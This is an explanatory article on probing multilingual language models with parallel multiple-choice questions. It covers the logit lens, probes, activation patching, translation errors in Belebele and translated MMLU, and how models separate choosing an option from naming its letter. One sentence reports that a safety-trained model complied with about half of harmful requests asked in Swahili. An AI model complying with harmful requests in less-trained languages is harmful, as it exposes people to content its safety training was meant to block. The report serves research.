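# Asking the same multiple-choice question in several languages to separate meaning from language inside a language model

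## How one question is asked in several languages to study a model's internals

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one piece at a time. Most models learned from text in many languages, usually with far more English than any other, and the same model can answer a question in English, French or Swahili. It is hard to see how the model gets from question to answer, because it computes with long lists of numbers. One way to study this is to write a multiple-choice question with the same meaning in several languages (a parallel question), give the model every version, and compare the numbers. Processing that is similar in every language presumably follows the meaning, while differences follow the language or something that varies with it. Most of the difficulty is in telling those last two apart.

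### From a prompt to the next token

The text that goes into a model is the prompt. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words in English and often fragments of words in other languages. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write one update as

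$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the internal state at token $i$ after layer $j$, a vector, and $f_j$ is what layer $j$ computes. Each layer only adds to the state, so the vector has the same number of entries at every layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because $f_j$ uses only token $i$ and the tokens before it, only the state at the final token, called the last-token state, can reflect the whole prompt.

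After the last layer, the model multiplies the last-token state by the unembedding matrix, a large table of numbers, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2, a family of open models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The smallest version has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state, and the largest has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers.

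The next token after a multiple-choice question should be the answer letter, such as A or B. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traces how the model Chinchilla produces that letter. At the final token, a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) pick out the letter in front of the correct option and copy it to the output. They find it partly through a feature that amounts to "the Nth label". The last-token state late in the model may therefore hold little more than the correct option's position, such as "the second one", and not the answer's meaning.

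### Lenses, probes and patches

Because states have the same length at every layer, a researcher can apply the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state as if it were the final one and see which words come out. This method is called the logit lens. In one example from Wendler and colleagues, the prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". The final layer ranks the Chinese word first, while intermediate layers decode to the English word "flower".

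The method detects only information that bears on the next token and misses information that the model stores for later layers. It also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes the tuned lens, which fits a correction for each layer so that its output resembles the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because they were looking for English in the intermediate layers, and a correction aimed at the final Chinese word would remove it.

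A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states without changing the model. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regressions to states from the middle layer of two models to predict grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. A successful probe shows that the states contain the information, but the model may not use it.

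Activation patching tests use directly. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a state from one run (the donor run) into the other (the receiving run), and lets the receiving run finish:

$$h_i^{(j)}(\text{receiving}) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(\text{donor})$$

If the output changes, the copied state carried something that the output depends on. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the correlational question of whether a model encodes something from the causal question of whether a component produces the behaviour. But a patch copies a whole vector at once, so if it turns a wrong "A" into a correct "B", the vector may have supplied the meaning of the answer or just the letter. To tell these apart, careful studies add a patch from an unrelated question whose answer is also B.

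### The design, stated exactly

Four things fix a prompt: the item $q$ (the question as such, whatever language it is in), the language $\ell$, the option order $\pi$, and the template $\tau$, meaning the constant wording around the question. Write the last-token state at layer $j$ as $h^{(j)}(q, \ell, \pi, \tau)$. With order and template held constant, there are two basic comparisons:

- $h^{(j)}(q, \ell)$ against $h^{(j)}(q, \ell')$: one item in two languages, which shows what a change of language changes.
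- $h^{(j)}(q, \ell)$ against $h^{(j)}(q', \ell)$: two items in one language, which shows what a change of content changes.

The similarity between translations has to be compared with the similarity between unrelated questions. Suppose the English and French versions of a question give states with a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. If two unrelated English questions also score 0.9, because both are multiple-choice questions that end in the same word, the first score is not evidence of shared meaning. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) therefore subtracts the average similarity of unrelated sentences from the average similarity of sentences and their translations. The difference is clearest in the middle layers.

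Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, turn the two comparisons into a contest. They take a set of requests in several languages and group the states at each layer in two ways, once by language and once by request. Then they compute a silhouette score $S$ for each grouping, which is high when states lie close to their own group and far from the nearest other one. The layer where content most outweighs language is

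$$L^{s} = \arg\max_{l}\left(S_l^{\text{request}} - S_l^{\text{language}}\right)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language score is high in the early layers, dips in the middle and rises again towards the end. The request score follows the opposite pattern. Translations of the same request cluster together only around the middle layers.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the states of all tokens in each sentence. At the first, middle and last layers of the small model Llama 3.2 1B, 98 or 99% of the sentences lay nearest to the average for their own language. Martins and Dunn infer that language dominates throughout, but the result supports a weaker claim. Averaging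 over a whole language removes differences in content, so distance to that average measures how easily the language can be recovered, not how near a sentence lies to its own translation. A small but constant offset between languages would produce the 99% even if translations clustered together. So a "language-neutral" middle layer, where one exists, is probably a layer where content outweighs language but the language is still easy to identify.

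### One question in English and French

Here is a parallel question with two options:

```
Question: Which animal lays eggs?
A. hen
B. cow
Answer:
```

```
Question: Quel animal pond des œufs ?
A. poule
B. vache
Answer:
```

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | the hen | the hen |
| Answer letter | A | A |
| Option order | hen, cow | hen, cow |
| Wording at the end | Answer: | Answer: |
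| Words in the question | 4 | 5 |
| Characters in the question | 23 | 27 |
| Tokens | depends on the tokeniser | depends on the tokeniser, usually more |
| Share of training text | large in most models | much smaller in most models |

In this toy example, keeping the template in English means both prompts end in the same token, but it also makes the French prompt a mixture of two languages that a French speaker would be unlikely to write. The word "animal" is also spelled the same in both languages, so if the logit lens showed it in a middle layer, nobody could tell which language it belonged to.

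To compare across items, researchers can ask a second question with the same options, such as "Which animal gives milk?" (in French, "Quel animal donne du lait ?"). The answer is now the cow, so the answer letter changes from A to B along with the content, and a difference between the two states could reflect either change. Swapping the options puts the cow at A but changes the option order. Because no single pair of prompts changes only the content, researchers have to spread the letters and orders over many items, which is why the formula includes $\pi$.

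### Why a letter and not free text

Free-text answers are much harder to score fairly across languages than multiple-choice answers, though they would be a more natural test of how a model handles French. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, had to accept "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" as French words for a shop, and used a multilingual dictionary to collect these alternatives. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, checked a model's supposed errors by hand and found that it had translated French "femme" as "woman" where the answer key had "wife". A multiple-choice item has one right answer, and the key stays the same in every language as long as the translation is sound.

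The output is also short and identical across languages. "A" is the correct output for the hen whether the question is in French or English. Wendler and colleagues, who studied words instead, note that a token like "an" occurs in English, French and German, so they had to hand-pick words that belonged to a single language. However, an answer letter shows nothing about how a model chooses which language to write in.

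Sentences in different languages differ in length, so the tenth token of one has no counterpart in the other, and copying a state between those positions (patching) makes little sense. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) recasts its tasks as multiple choice because patching needs key tokens that line up. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) use Belebele, a reading test with versions in 122 language varieties, and end every prompt with "Answer:". They also checked that each of the four answer letters is a single token. The final prompt token is the same and has the same function in each language, even though it may be the 80th token in one and the 120th in another.

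### Switching language switches a bundle

Runs of the same question in two languages, such as French and English, differ in several ways at once: the words, sometimes the script, the length of the text, how the tokeniser splits it, and how much text in that language the model learned from. Comparing the runs within an item gives the combined effect of these differences, but not how much each contributed.

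Some of these differences are very large. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and German 0.17%, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Even EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, drew half its text from English and around 6% from French for most of its training, according to Körner and colleagues. If a French state looks weaker or noisier than its English counterpart, the cause may be the language itself, or it may be that the model was trained on about an eighth as much French text as English.

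Differences in tokenization can mislead in the same way. When Wendler and colleagues asked Llama-2 to repeat a word in French, German or Russian, the English version showed up first in the middle layers. For Chinese, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this is more likely due to tokenization than to a privileged place for Chinese in the model. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

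Separating the effect of a language's share of the training data from the effect of its tokenisation usually requires training models for that purpose. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and varied the share of English from 20% to 90%, with a tokeniser built from equal amounts of each language. Features that respond to many languages peaked in the middle layers of the 12-layer models at every mixture. The same peak appeared in a model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so a dominant language does not create it. The tokeniser still broke Arabic words into fragments, which the first few layers reassembled, so the experiment did not fully remove differences in tokenisation.

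A French speaker who uses a model is affected by all of these differences at once, so their combined effect is the right thing to measure if the question is whether French users get worse answers. The differences need to be separated when the claim is about language itself, for instance that a model "thinks in English".

### The dispute behind the design

Much of this research started from that claim. The claim also matters in practice because safety training happens mostly in English and a few other large languages, and may not carry over to the rest. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one model given standard safety training in English, Chinese and Korean still complied with about half of the harmful requests in Swahili.

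Wendler and colleagues used short tasks in which the right next word was obvious, such as translating a French word into Chinese after four worked examples. In the largest Llama-2, the logit lens produced near-random tokens through layer 40. From layer 41 to 70 it produced the right word, mostly in English, and in the last ten layers the Chinese word took over. They propose that the middle layers use a space of concepts that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. They rejected the more obvious explanation, that the model translates into English and back, because most of each state in those layers pointed in directions that have little to do with any output word, so the state could not simply be an English word.

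Dumas and colleagues then tested the idea by patching. The donor run translated "book" from German to Italian, and the receiving run translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied over the last-token state, one layer at a time:

- Up to layer 11, the patch made no difference, and the output was "lemon" in Chinese.
- From layer 12 to about 16, the output was "lemon" in Italian.
- After that, it was "book" in Italian.

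The output language had entered the state before the concept did, and the two could be separated. This doesn't prove that concepts are language-neutral, because the model could still represent "book-in-German" as a single unit and translate from there. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five prompts in different languages and put the average in place of the word to be translated. The model then produced the right Chinese word with a higher probability than with a state from a single prompt. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should have been incoherent. The result held in several other models.

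This is strong evidence for a shared representation of simple nouns, but it covers little else. The improvement should also be discounted somewhat. Körner and colleagues repeated the experiment on EuroLLM, read the outputs, and found that some of the apparent gains came from the model switching to a different sense of an ambiguous word or translating a word it had previously copied. They also found that some languages connect to the shared space better than others. Brinkmann and colleagues extend the evidence to grammar. Removing the features that two or more languages shared cut their probes' accuracy in Llama-3-8B to 61%, close to guessing.

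Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) conclude that the answer to the question in their title, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, is close to yes. They had four models write whole sentences and checked, for each word, whether its English equivalent had appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the most multilingual training. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the" and "of". The researchers also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the internal states, and vectors from English sentences worked best even when the output was in another language. They argue that vectors from any language would work equally well if concepts were universal.

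The bundle weakens that last step. A model that has seen far more English may give a cleaner estimate of "animal" from English sentences than from Dutch ones, even if both estimates aim at the same shared concept. The two camps also partly agree, since Wendler and colleagues too describe a concept space biased toward English. Schut and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain much of the gap, since choosing one obvious word is unlike writing a sentence, and a model may encode a concept in one form and use another when it writes. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) supports a third view, that models work partly in a separate space for each language.

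Part of the disagreement may come from the methods used. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a probe that asks which language's typical states a given state most resembles to the same internal states. The logit lens found the most English, while results from the other two leaned towards the language of the prompt. In the word-level tasks, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2 and a weaker one in Aya-23 and Apertus, which had more multilingual training. Bayazit and colleagues do not say which method is right, because there is no independent record of what language a state is "in". A multiple-choice question at least gives all the methods a shared reference point, which is whether the model outputs the correct letter.

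## Belebele and translated MMLU: does the question stay the same?

Comparing a model's states for one item in two languages shows the effect of language only if the item is the same in both. Researchers usually take their questions from an existing set, such as Belebele or a translation of MMLU (a large English collection of four-option exam questions), and rely on its translators. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found enough errors in such translations to account for much of the performance gap between English and other well-supported languages.

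### How Belebele came about

Belebele has 900 questions about 488 short passages, each with four options and one correct answer, in 122 language variants. These cover 115 distinct languages, because some languages appear in two scripts. In *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) took the passages from FLORES-200, a machine translation test set. Its makers chose English texts from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage and had them translated by native speakers of the other languages who also knew English well. On average, an English passage has 79 words, a question 13 and an option 4.

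Annotators at a language-services company then wrote the questions in English. Answering had to require the passage but no outside knowledge. Wrong options had to be plausible, and if the correct option repeated the passage word for word, some of the wrong ones had to do so too. The annotators worked in five rounds, with feedback after each. Bandarkar and colleagues checked samples by hand and every question by program, for instance to see whether the correct option shared more words with the passage than the wrong ones did. They discarded about 20% of the questions in the last round. A simple classifier based only on which words occurred got 28% of the final questions right, compared with 25% for guessing and 44% on MCTest, an older reading test. A low figure is also useful for research on a model's internals. A model could exploit word overlap in any language, and its states might then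 look alike across languages for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

For the other languages, people fluent in both English and the target language translated the questions and options without machine translation, and a second person proofread each one. The translators could see the existing passage and had to follow its translation choices even where they disagreed. This kept the questions consistent with the passages but made some wording less natural. For example, one Hungarian passage uses the spelling "Jesus", so the question does too, although the translator might have preferred "Jézus".

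To measure human performance, four authors each answered about 30 English questions without seeing the key. They averaged 97.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 93.1 to 99.5% for the full set. The other 121 variants have no such figure, so when a model does worse in Tibetan than in English, nobody knows how much worse a Tibetan reader would do. Bandarkar and colleagues write that Belebele is equally challenging in all languages, but they also list limitations. The translators found errors in the FLORES passages, especially in languages with few resources, and had to work around them because the passages were already public. Bandarkar and colleagues also warn that translated style may keep scores in other languages from being directly comparable with English.

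Even the sample item printed to illustrate the dataset changes meaning between languages. The English question asks which of four things the passage does not mention as affected by an insect's ability to fly, and one option is "life span". The Portuguese version has "vida útil", which normally refers to the service life of a product. In Khmer, the option "efficiency" has become "flight efficiency". The Khmer question itself appears to ask what Australia's former government thought ratifying the Kyoto Protocol would damage, and isn't about insects. This error may be in the printed figure and not in the dataset, but a researcher who reads only English would not notice it in either place.

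### The alternatives

In XCOPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and in XStoryCloze the better ending for a short story. In HellaSwag, the model also picks the best continuation of a text, but from four options. The Okapi project translated HellaSwag with ChatGPT models. Global-MMLU, a widely used translation of MMLU, was made with Google Translate and crowdsourced corrections. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, point out that people corrected only about 20% of its texts, and that its questions and options were machine-translated separately.

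| Set | Languages | Options | Test items | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 122 variants | 4 | 900 | Human |
| XCOPA | 11, plus the English original | 2 | 500 | Human |
| XStoryCloze | 10, plus the English original | 2 | About 1,500 | Human |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | 4 | About 14,000 | Machine, partly corrected by people |
| HellaSwag (Okapi) | 26 | 4 | About 10,000 | Machine |

With two options, guessing gets half the items right, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model understood the question. MMLU has the most items, but it tests knowledge, and a model may have learned a fact from English text without being able to retrieve it in Swahili. Belebele mostly avoids this problem because its passages supply the relevant facts.

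### Errors from the translator and errors from the original

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed audit so far, examines EU20, a collection of five English tests machine-translated with DeepL into 20 official EU languages. The tests include MMLU, ARC's school science questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

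One professional translator or linguist for each of nine languages first marked every error in 25 items. They marked an average of about six stretches of text per item, including both changes of meaning and awkward phrasing, which covered 11% of the characters. Four language models and a specialised error detector then marked the same items. GPT-5.2 came closest to the humans, with an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 means exact agreement. The other systems scored between 0.13 and 0.28, so automatic marks are a rough guide at best.

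To estimate the effect on scores, Thellmann and colleagues took 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and collected 4,993 answers from eight models. They fitted the equation

$$\Pr(\text{correct in translation}) = \sigma\left(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_{EN}\, y^{EN} + C\right)$$

$T$ is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, $S$ is 1 if the English source has a problem, and $y^{EN}$ is 1 if the same model answers the English version correctly. $C$ accounts for average differences between languages, tests and models, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

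According to GPT-5.2's marks, 63% of the answers were to questions whose translation had at least one error. Pooling the marks of all four language models lowers this share to about half. About 15% of the items had a problem in the English source. Accuracy was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points lower when the translation had an error, depending on which model marked the errors. Among questions that the model being tested had answered correctly in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Accuracy was about 3.5 points lower when the source had a problem, but this difference was not clearly different from zero.

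Thellmann and colleagues multiply GPT-5.2's error rate by its estimated effect (63% times 6.8 points) and get an overall loss of about 4.3 points. In the same data, the models answered 73% of the questions correctly in English and 59% in translation, so marked errors would account for a little under a third of the gap. This estimate is correlational and could be too high or too low. Long, intricate questions are harder to translate and may also be harder to answer in a language the model knows less well, which would inflate the estimate, while unreliable marks would shrink it. Correcting for the errors hardly changed the ranking of the models, but research on internals compares languages within one model, so a stable ranking is little evidence that translation errors don't affect its results.

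Some of the errors leave a question with no sound answer, or with a different one:

- In a Slovene MMLU item on moral judgement, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno", so two of the four options are identical.
- In a Danish law question, a 200-acre tract of land is 200 acres at first and 200 hectares later, about two and a half times as large.
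- A French medical question about a 14-year-old boy with breast growth later refers to "cette patiente", a female patient, for whom the symptom means something else.
- A Danish science question about stopping distance became one about stopping time.

Other errors were already in the English originals. One ARC question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeats this. Comparing the model's states on the two versions is still fair because both contain the same error. Another question has the odd phrase "rate of speed", which the Danish translation corrects. The Danish question is therefore better than the original but no longer quite parallel to it.

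NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026), in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, saw the same thing when they had leading language models translate test items into Indian languages. The models sometimes repaired inconsistencies in the English. They also weakened words like "except", "not" and "least", which can change the correct answer, and translated opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" too similarly. The translations generally read fluently, so fluency is a poor check on whether the meaning was preserved.

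### How much of the gap was real

Human translations can contain such errors too. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators translated into ten languages. Its answers are numbers rather than letters, so it is only a comparison case, but it shows how much a few bad items can distort scores. In the original version, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Many of the models did worse in French than in Swahili or Telugu, which is hard to explain by the amount of training text.

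Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced this to two causes. The program that extracted the answer assumed English punctuation, so it read "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2, and it missed numbers in Bengali digits. The translations also had errors. In German, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", and a question about girls who are *not* in the scouts was missing the word "not". The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the two repairs.

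| Model and language | Original | Answer extraction fixed | Questions fixed too | English after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 99.6 |

For GPT-5, the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions out of 250. In German, the whole gain came from the corrected questions and none from the extraction. Weaker models still had real gaps. GPT OSS 20B, for example, had one of 18 points between English and Swahili.

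However, the near-perfect scores partly result from how the questions were corrected. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini translate them again, and repeated this or reworded the English until the models could solve them. A question that was hard only because of the language could have become easier in the process. The method also misses errors that don't stop models from solving the problem. One German problem said Thursday instead of Tuesday, but most models worked out what it meant, and only a manual check found the error. Still, anyone who reads German can confirm the mistakes above, so the original gap was clearly too large.

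Answer extraction is much less of a problem when the output is a letter, so mainly the translation half of this result applies to multiple choice. On Belebele, Llama 2 70B scored 90.9% in English, 86.4% in French, 84.6% in German and 25.7% in Tibetan. Translation errors that lower scores by several points could plausibly produce a difference like that between English and French, but they could hardly explain the fall to the level of guessing in Tibetan. Neither audit covered Belebele, though, and its translations went through more checking than DeepL's.

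### When nothing is mistranslated

A translation can be accurate and still change the task. Yukhymenko and colleagues give an example from a Ukrainian version of Winogrande, a test in which the model must choose which of two nouns fills a gap. In the example, people worried that wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of them was not ruined. In English, "was" fits both nouns. In Ukrainian, the past tense agrees with the noun in gender, and the translation used the neuter form "було". "Bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine, so the verb ending shows that the answer is "bed".

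They retranslated the test and replaced the verb with a form that lists all possible endings. This removes the cue, but no Ukrainian would write such a sentence. Three of the four models scored 2.3 to 5.5 points higher on the new Ukrainian version. Gemma 3 12B, which had done best on the old one, scored 3.9 points lower. It may have been using the endings, but a difference of this size on fewer than 1,300 items is weak evidence.

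When a machine translates the options without the question, it can produce options that don't fit the question grammatically or make no sense. In the Ukrainian MMLU versions that Yukhymenko and colleagues checked, "aquatic organism" became "watery organism", and "Only I", where I is a Roman numeral, became "only me". Such an option is easy to rule out, and if it is the correct one, the model may reject it because of the bad translation.

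Style is harder to deal with because it affects every item. Translated text tends to follow the word order and word choices of its source, which researchers call translationese. In Belebele, the English questions are originals and all the others are translations, so a probe that separates English states from the rest may be partly detecting the difference between original and translated text. Adding more languages from the same dataset would not help, since they are all translations too.

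The best answer to a question can depend on culture, even when the translation is accurate. "At what age do children start preschool?" has different answers in the United States and China, and a model may reasonably take the language of the question as a hint about which country the user means. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, separated language from culture by naming the country in the question. They asked everyday questions about the United States and another country, in both English and the other country's language. They used 500 questions for each combination of language and country, and the models answered in short free text.

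Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 on questions about China in Chinese and 70 on the same questions in English. Across eight models, asking in the local language raised the average score by 8.8 points for China and 15.7 for Indonesia, but lowered it by about one point for Iran. The local-language questions were written for each country, while the English versions and their accepted answers were translations, so part of the advantage may come from translation rather than from a match between language and culture.

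Belebele mostly avoids the problem because the passage contains the answer. MMLU has the problem because many of its questions are about Western, particularly American, subjects. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cite earlier work in which model rankings changed on the culturally sensitive part of MMLU.

### What a shift would look like inside the model

None of these audits recorded internal states for items with known translation errors, so one can only predict their effects from the design. Write $q$ for the English question and $q_\ell$ for the question that the translation into language $\ell$ really asks. Leaving out the layer, the option order and the template, the difference between the two states splits into

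$$h(q_\ell, \ell) - h(q, \text{en}) = \underbrace{h(q_\ell, \ell) - h(q_\ell, \text{en})}_{\text{change of language}} + \underbrace{h(q_\ell, \text{en}) - h(q, \text{en})}_{\text{translation shift}}$$

The researcher wants to measure the first part but measures the sum of the two. The second part is close to zero only if $q_\ell$ and $q$ mean the same thing and the model treats them the same way.

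A plain mistranslation, such as "stopping time" for "stopping distance", should make the second part large in the middle layers, where Yang and colleagues found that translations of the same request normally cluster. The translated item would be separated from its original there, and the model might choose a different letter. This looks the same as a transfer failure, although the model may have answered the translated question correctly. Patching in the English state could even appear to fix the error, because that state carries the answer to the English question.

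The model can distinguish the two identical Slovene options only by their place in the list. If one of them is correct, the probability should split between their two letters in the last layers, and only in Slovene. Someone who can't read the options could easily see this split and wrongly conclude that the model understands Slovene poorly.

Grammatical cues would make the model's processing of the two languages look more alike than it is. A model that uses the Ukrainian verb ending to choose an answer reaches the same letter as in English, so the last-token states may match near the output even though the model reached the answer differently. The logit lens might show the correct letter earlier in Ukrainian, but deleting the first half of the sentence is a more direct test. If the model still picks the right noun, it didn't need the meaning of the whole sentence.

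Translationese should appear mainly as a constant offset shared by all items in a language. Subtracting the language's average state removes this offset, so translationese has little effect on comparisons between items. It does make the offset itself harder to interpret, because the average reflects both the language and its translators' habits.

In the model's internal states, a cultural difference would look like a mistranslation, with a gap in content on some items and not others. But the items affected by a cultural difference would cluster by topic. Ying and colleagues' design could isolate this difference by changing the country while keeping the language fixed, and vice versa. They looked inside the models and found that the proportion of language-specific neurons tended to be higher when the question was about the culture matching the language. Culture therefore probably affects the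 states in a way that we would miss if we interpreted them only in terms of language.

### Remedies and what they cost

Back-translation is the easiest check. A machine translates the question back into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. Running the back-translated question through the model in English also gives a rough estimate of the second part of the equation above. Back-translation would catch the lost "not" and the hectares, but it would miss the Ukrainian verb ending, which disappears in English. The machine translator may also hide errors by repairing odd text.

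Translating the questions back into English also adds errors. In Belebele's original tests, Llama-2-chat 70B answered 78.8% of the English questions correctly, but averaged 57.1% on English versions that a machine had translated back from 91 languages. Machine translation has improved a lot since 2023, but for languages with little training text, the translation back into English may still be worse than the translation being tested.

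Review by native speakers catches more problems, including cues and unnatural phrasing, but takes far more work. Checking Belebele in ten languages would mean reading 9,000 translated questions with their passages. One reviewer per language is not really enough, because people disagree about what counts as an error. Thellmann and colleagues had only one per language, so they could not measure this disagreement. Reviewers also need to be fluent in both languages, because someone who sees only the translation can judge whether it reads well but not whether it still asks the same thing.

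A middle option is to retranslate the questions with a stronger model. Yukhymenko and colleagues translate each question together with its options, generate several candidates, and have a model rank the candidates, presented in different orders, and then correct the top-ranked one. With five candidates, this takes 11 model calls per item, or about 154,000 for the MMLU test questions in one language. A judge model rated their Ukrainian translation better on 62% of the items and the older Global-MMLU translation better on 14%.

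They also count higher scores as evidence of better translations, which is only partly right, since a leaked answer raises scores too. For Bulgarian, where they could compare their work with professional translations, all four models scored higher on the professional version of Winogrande, and three scored higher on that of MMLU.

Dropping a flawed item from a parallel set means dropping it in every language, even if only one translation is bad. If 5% of the translations in each language were flawed, independently of each other, 60% of the items would survive in ten languages and 36% in twenty, or about 540 and 320 of Belebele's 900 questions. A researcher who flags the items that models get wrong, as Peter and colleagues did, will throw out genuine transfer failures along with the bad translations, so the reviewer should not know which items the model failed.

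Writing questions natively in each language avoids translationese, but the questions are then no longer parallel across languages, and they can still be flawed. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU, a collection of questions from Indian examinations, and removed more than 3,500. Most of those removed were incomplete, for instance because the options referred to numbered statements that were missing. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher after the clean-up.

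A paraphrase baseline shows how much the model's internal state moves when only the wording changes. The researcher rewrites each English question in other English words and measures how similar the two states are. Unrelated questions give the lower reference point and paraphrases the upper one. Suppose that unrelated questions have a cosine similarity of 0.80, paraphrases 0.95 and French translations 0.93. Then switching to French moves the state only slightly more than rewording does, so little of the movement can be attributed to language. If the translations score 0.85 instead, more than the wording has changed, but the cause could still be a translation error.

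A paraphrase baseline requires one more version of each question, one more run per version, and a check that the paraphrases haven't changed the meaning. Ideally, the other language would have a baseline too, because rewording may affect a model more in Swahili than in English. The paraphrases should also keep the options in the same order.

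## Option order and answer letters: separating the choice from its label

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right option and output the letter that goes with it. Parallel questions usually list the options in the same order in every language, so the correct letter is also the same. If the model's internal states match across languages, they may reflect a shared meaning, or only a shared letter or place in the list. Experiments in English suggest that models handle the choice and the letter at different points in the prompt.

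### The winner's place comes before its letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 100 colour questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?", each with four colours to choose from. The question states the answer, so the model only has to find it in the list and name its letter. They also used 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, whose answers can't be copied from the question. Every prompt ended in "Answer: (".

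They first trained a probe to predict whether an option was correct from the model's state at the line break after it. They used 90% of the ARC-Easy questions for training and the rest for testing. The probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and stayed high to the end. Without further training, it also picked the right option in every colour question from layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen. The state after each option therefore seems to contain a general signal of whether that option is correct.

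Wong and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the winner among all four options. They trained it separately at the end of the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (". At the end of the options, the probe could identify the winner from the middle layers. At the answer prefix, it performed poorly until late in the model, then improved sharply.

In an ordinary prompt the first option is always A, so a probe that outputs "A" may have found the letter or the first place in the list. To separate them, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random and left the option texts where they were. A colour question might then look like this:

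```
(C) white
(A) grey
(D) black
(B) brown
```

White is still first, but the correct output is now C. They ran the old probes on the new prompts without retraining them and scored the results in two ways.

| Where the probe reads the state | Scored by the new letter | Scored by the option's place |
|---|---|---|
| End of the last option | Fails at every layer | Works well in the middle layers |
| Answer prefix, late layers | Nearly perfect | Fails |

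Once the model has read the last option, its states show the position of the option it has chosen, but that option's letter appears only near the point where the model has to output it. Wong and colleagues conclude that models first select an option and then look up its letter, a step they call binding.

They describe the first stage as a choice in "content space", which is easy to misread as a choice based on meaning. The probe has only four possible outputs, one for each option position, so it can't distinguish hens from cows. At the end of the options, it detects a position, such as "the first one", that isn't tied to a letter but hasn't been shown to carry meaning either.

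Earlier work had looked only at the last token, where the letter is already forming. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) patched the last-token state from one version of a question into another version that had the correct option in a different place. In the 32-layer model Olmo 7B Instruct, patching layer 24 switched the output to the first version's letter, both on colour questions and on HellaSwag. The logit lens showed the letter's score rising most at layers 26 and 29, slightly after the layer where the patch took effect.

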